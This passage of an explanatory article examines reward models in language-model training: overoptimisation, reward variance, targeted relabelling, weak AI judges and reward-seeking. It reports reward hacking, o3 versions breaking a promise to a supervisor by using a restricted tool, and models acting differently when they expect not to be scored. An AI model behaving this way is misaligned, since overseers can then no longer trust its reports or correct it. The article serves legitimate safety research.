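The learned reward is wrong only about the misleading answer, so its average error is 0.005 × 1.1 = 0.0055. It also ranks 98% of pairs of different answers correctly. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will always give the misleading answer, which has a true value of 0.

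The misleading answer can win only if errors in the reward close the gap of 1.0 between it and the good answer. The smallest average error that can do this is 0.005 × 1.0 = 0.005, from overrating only the rare misleading answer. An average error below 0.005 would therefore guarantee that the policy picks the good answer. If only one answer in 100,000 were misleading, the error would have to be below 0.00001. The required accuracy depends on how rare the worst overrated behaviour is in the data, which a developer usually doesn't know.

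The reward's accuracy also changes as the policy changes. Once the policy stops giving mediocre answers and chooses only between good and misleading ones, the unchanged reward ranks every pair of different answers incorrectly, so its accuracy falls from 98% to 0%.

The usual safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

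starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting probabilities are the same as the shares in the table, λ = 0.1 leads to good answers 97% of the time and misleading ones 3% of the time, which is an excellent result. With λ = 0.01, the misleading answer takes over and appears 99.5% of the time. And if the learned reward for the misleading answer were 3 instead of 1.1, even λ = 0.1 would give almost nothing but misleading answers. The right strength depends on how much the reward overrates its worst mistake. Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem persists with penalties of this type, which is consistent with what Liu, Yu and colleagues saw.

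### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even a reward that ranks every answer correctly can be poor to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Rankings don't determine those gaps, just as they didn't determine the size of the grasping bonus for the robot arm.

Suppose the policy writes answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank A above B, but the push towards A in each training step is proportional to the difference between the two scores, so it is 50 times weaker with the second reward.

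Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward. Here it is 0.25 for the first reward and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 / (variance)^(1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, even if the reward is very accurate.

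In the example, a developer could multiply the second reward by 50. That doesn't help when a reward uses most of its range on answers the policy rarely writes and gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones. The same reward can therefore work well for one chatbot and badly for another.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the truth, fitted other reward models to its preferences, and put them all on the same scale. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open chatbot, on each reward:

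| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other LLMs' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to other LLMs' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

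The squeezed reward made no ranking errors, yet the chatbot's true reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. That advantage doesn't last, because with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall. Higher variance in the reward helps the policy change quickly, and accuracy determines whether those changes raise the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted early progress best, although this result comes from only a handful of rewards.

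The table also shows that a fixed test set can overstate how accurate a reward is on the policy's own answers. The reward fitted to other LLMs' answers was right on 76.2% of pairs of such answers, but on only 58.7% of pairs that the policy wrote before any reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that rewards with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

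### What fresh labels can repair

The obvious fix is to label the policy's own answers and train on them. Replacing half of the training pairs with fresh ones raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 64.0% and hardly changed accuracy on the other answers. Replacing the rest added only 2 more points and lowered accuracy on the other answers by nearly 13, so a mixture seems sensible.

If the labels come from people or an expensive judge, it also makes sense to choose which answers to label. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for conflicts between the reward model and the policy before training. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program ranks them by reward and by the probability that the policy gives them. If Kendall's tau between the two rankings is low, the program computes a conflict score for every answer:

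conflict = | standardised reward − standardised log-probability |

"Standardised" means measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 below, its conflict score is 2.5. When the average conflict score of the eight answers exceeds a threshold, all eight go to the labeller. The reward model then trains on the new labels, and the policy trains on the improved reward.

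In the tests, both models had deliberate gaps in their knowledge. For the safety task, the policy had learned about seven categories of harm, and the reward model about eight, with one category in common. A stronger reward model played the part of the human labeller. The table shows the results at the strictest thresholds:

| New labels | Safety task (lower is safer) | Helpfulness task (higher is better) |
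| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| The same number of random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Answers with high conflict | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Targeting the conflicts clearly helped, but on both tasks more than half of the improvement came from simply having fresh labels. Using GPT-4o as the labeller gave similar results, so the improvement doesn't depend on one model's judgments.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues also report that stricter thresholds worked better despite selecting fewer answers, which they take as evidence that the most extreme conflicts matter most. However, the random labels show the same pattern. On the safety task, their score improved from 2.27 to −0.64 when their number was reduced to match the stricter threshold. Choosing more extreme conflicts can't explain that, so something else in the set-up must make smaller sets of labels work better.

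The method treats answers as safe when the policy and the reward agree on them. This is reasonable for a strong starting model, but it becomes risky when the process repeats, because each round starts from the policy trained in the previous one. If that policy has already learned an overrated behaviour, it gives the behaviour a high probability and the reward gives it a high score, so the program finds no conflict and doesn't send the answer for labelling.

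The first round of sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If one answer in 200 is misleading, as in the earlier example, a sample of eight has only about a 4% chance of including one. Sampling again during training makes such answers easier to catch, because the policy produces more of them as it learns to exploit the reward.

New labels can only be as good as the judge that produces them. If gpt-oss-120b had relabelled the misleading answers in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, it would have given them high scores, and the smaller judge would have become even more confident about them. New labels fix a reward that copies its judge badly or wasn't trained on the policy's current behaviour. When the judge is wrong, the correction has to come from another source, and in that experiment it came from people reading the answers.

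### How good the strongest judges are

Stronger judges than the ones in these experiments are now available, and they might not overrate the same answers. But even recent models are poor judges on some questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a question whose answer no program can check.

Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the labellers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus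 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the test can't rank the models reliably. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers and the model both had too few resources. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

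Reinforcement learning normally compares answers to the same prompt, and Fable 5 may be worse at those comparisons. It was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different prompts. If those 74 are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. The sample is small, but guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-prompt pairs, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. This bias would be consistent, so asking the judge again would not remove it.

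The weakness doesn't extend to research in general. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models design a series of experiments on a given problem and draw conclusions from the results, while a separate model writes the code. The best one, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the estimate is rough (the 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). The two tests measure different skills, but a likely reason for the contrast is that experimental results can correct a bad idea, while a judge comparing two written proposals has no results to use.

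### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a reward without any concept of reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A more capable model may also infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and uses "grader" to mean any automated process that scores the model, including a reward model.

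Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore change what the model believes about the grader:

1. They train one copy of the model on invented articles, textbooks and papers in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite.
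2. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

If the model follows the grader, the two copies' behaviour will differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. A capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test, so the researchers didn't just state it there.

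They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
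| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested only the late version that believed in an honest grader would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, but that honesty depended largely on what the model thought would earn reward.

The same trend appeared with coding-style preferences that have no moral content, such as whether to use a for-loop. Over training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers instead, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little, so it hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The strength of the trend varied between tests. The versions of o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training that the versions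 tested here lacked.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The gap grew much less for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also found to cheat less.

Reward-seeking makes a test with a stronger judge less informative. If the policy can infer what the stronger judge rewards, it can satisfy that judge during the test and behave differently when it predicts that its output won't be scored. Training on more labels may not help either, because the model might learn only that the grader now rewards different things. Reading the model's written reasoning catches some reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit it, two of the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts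 but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.
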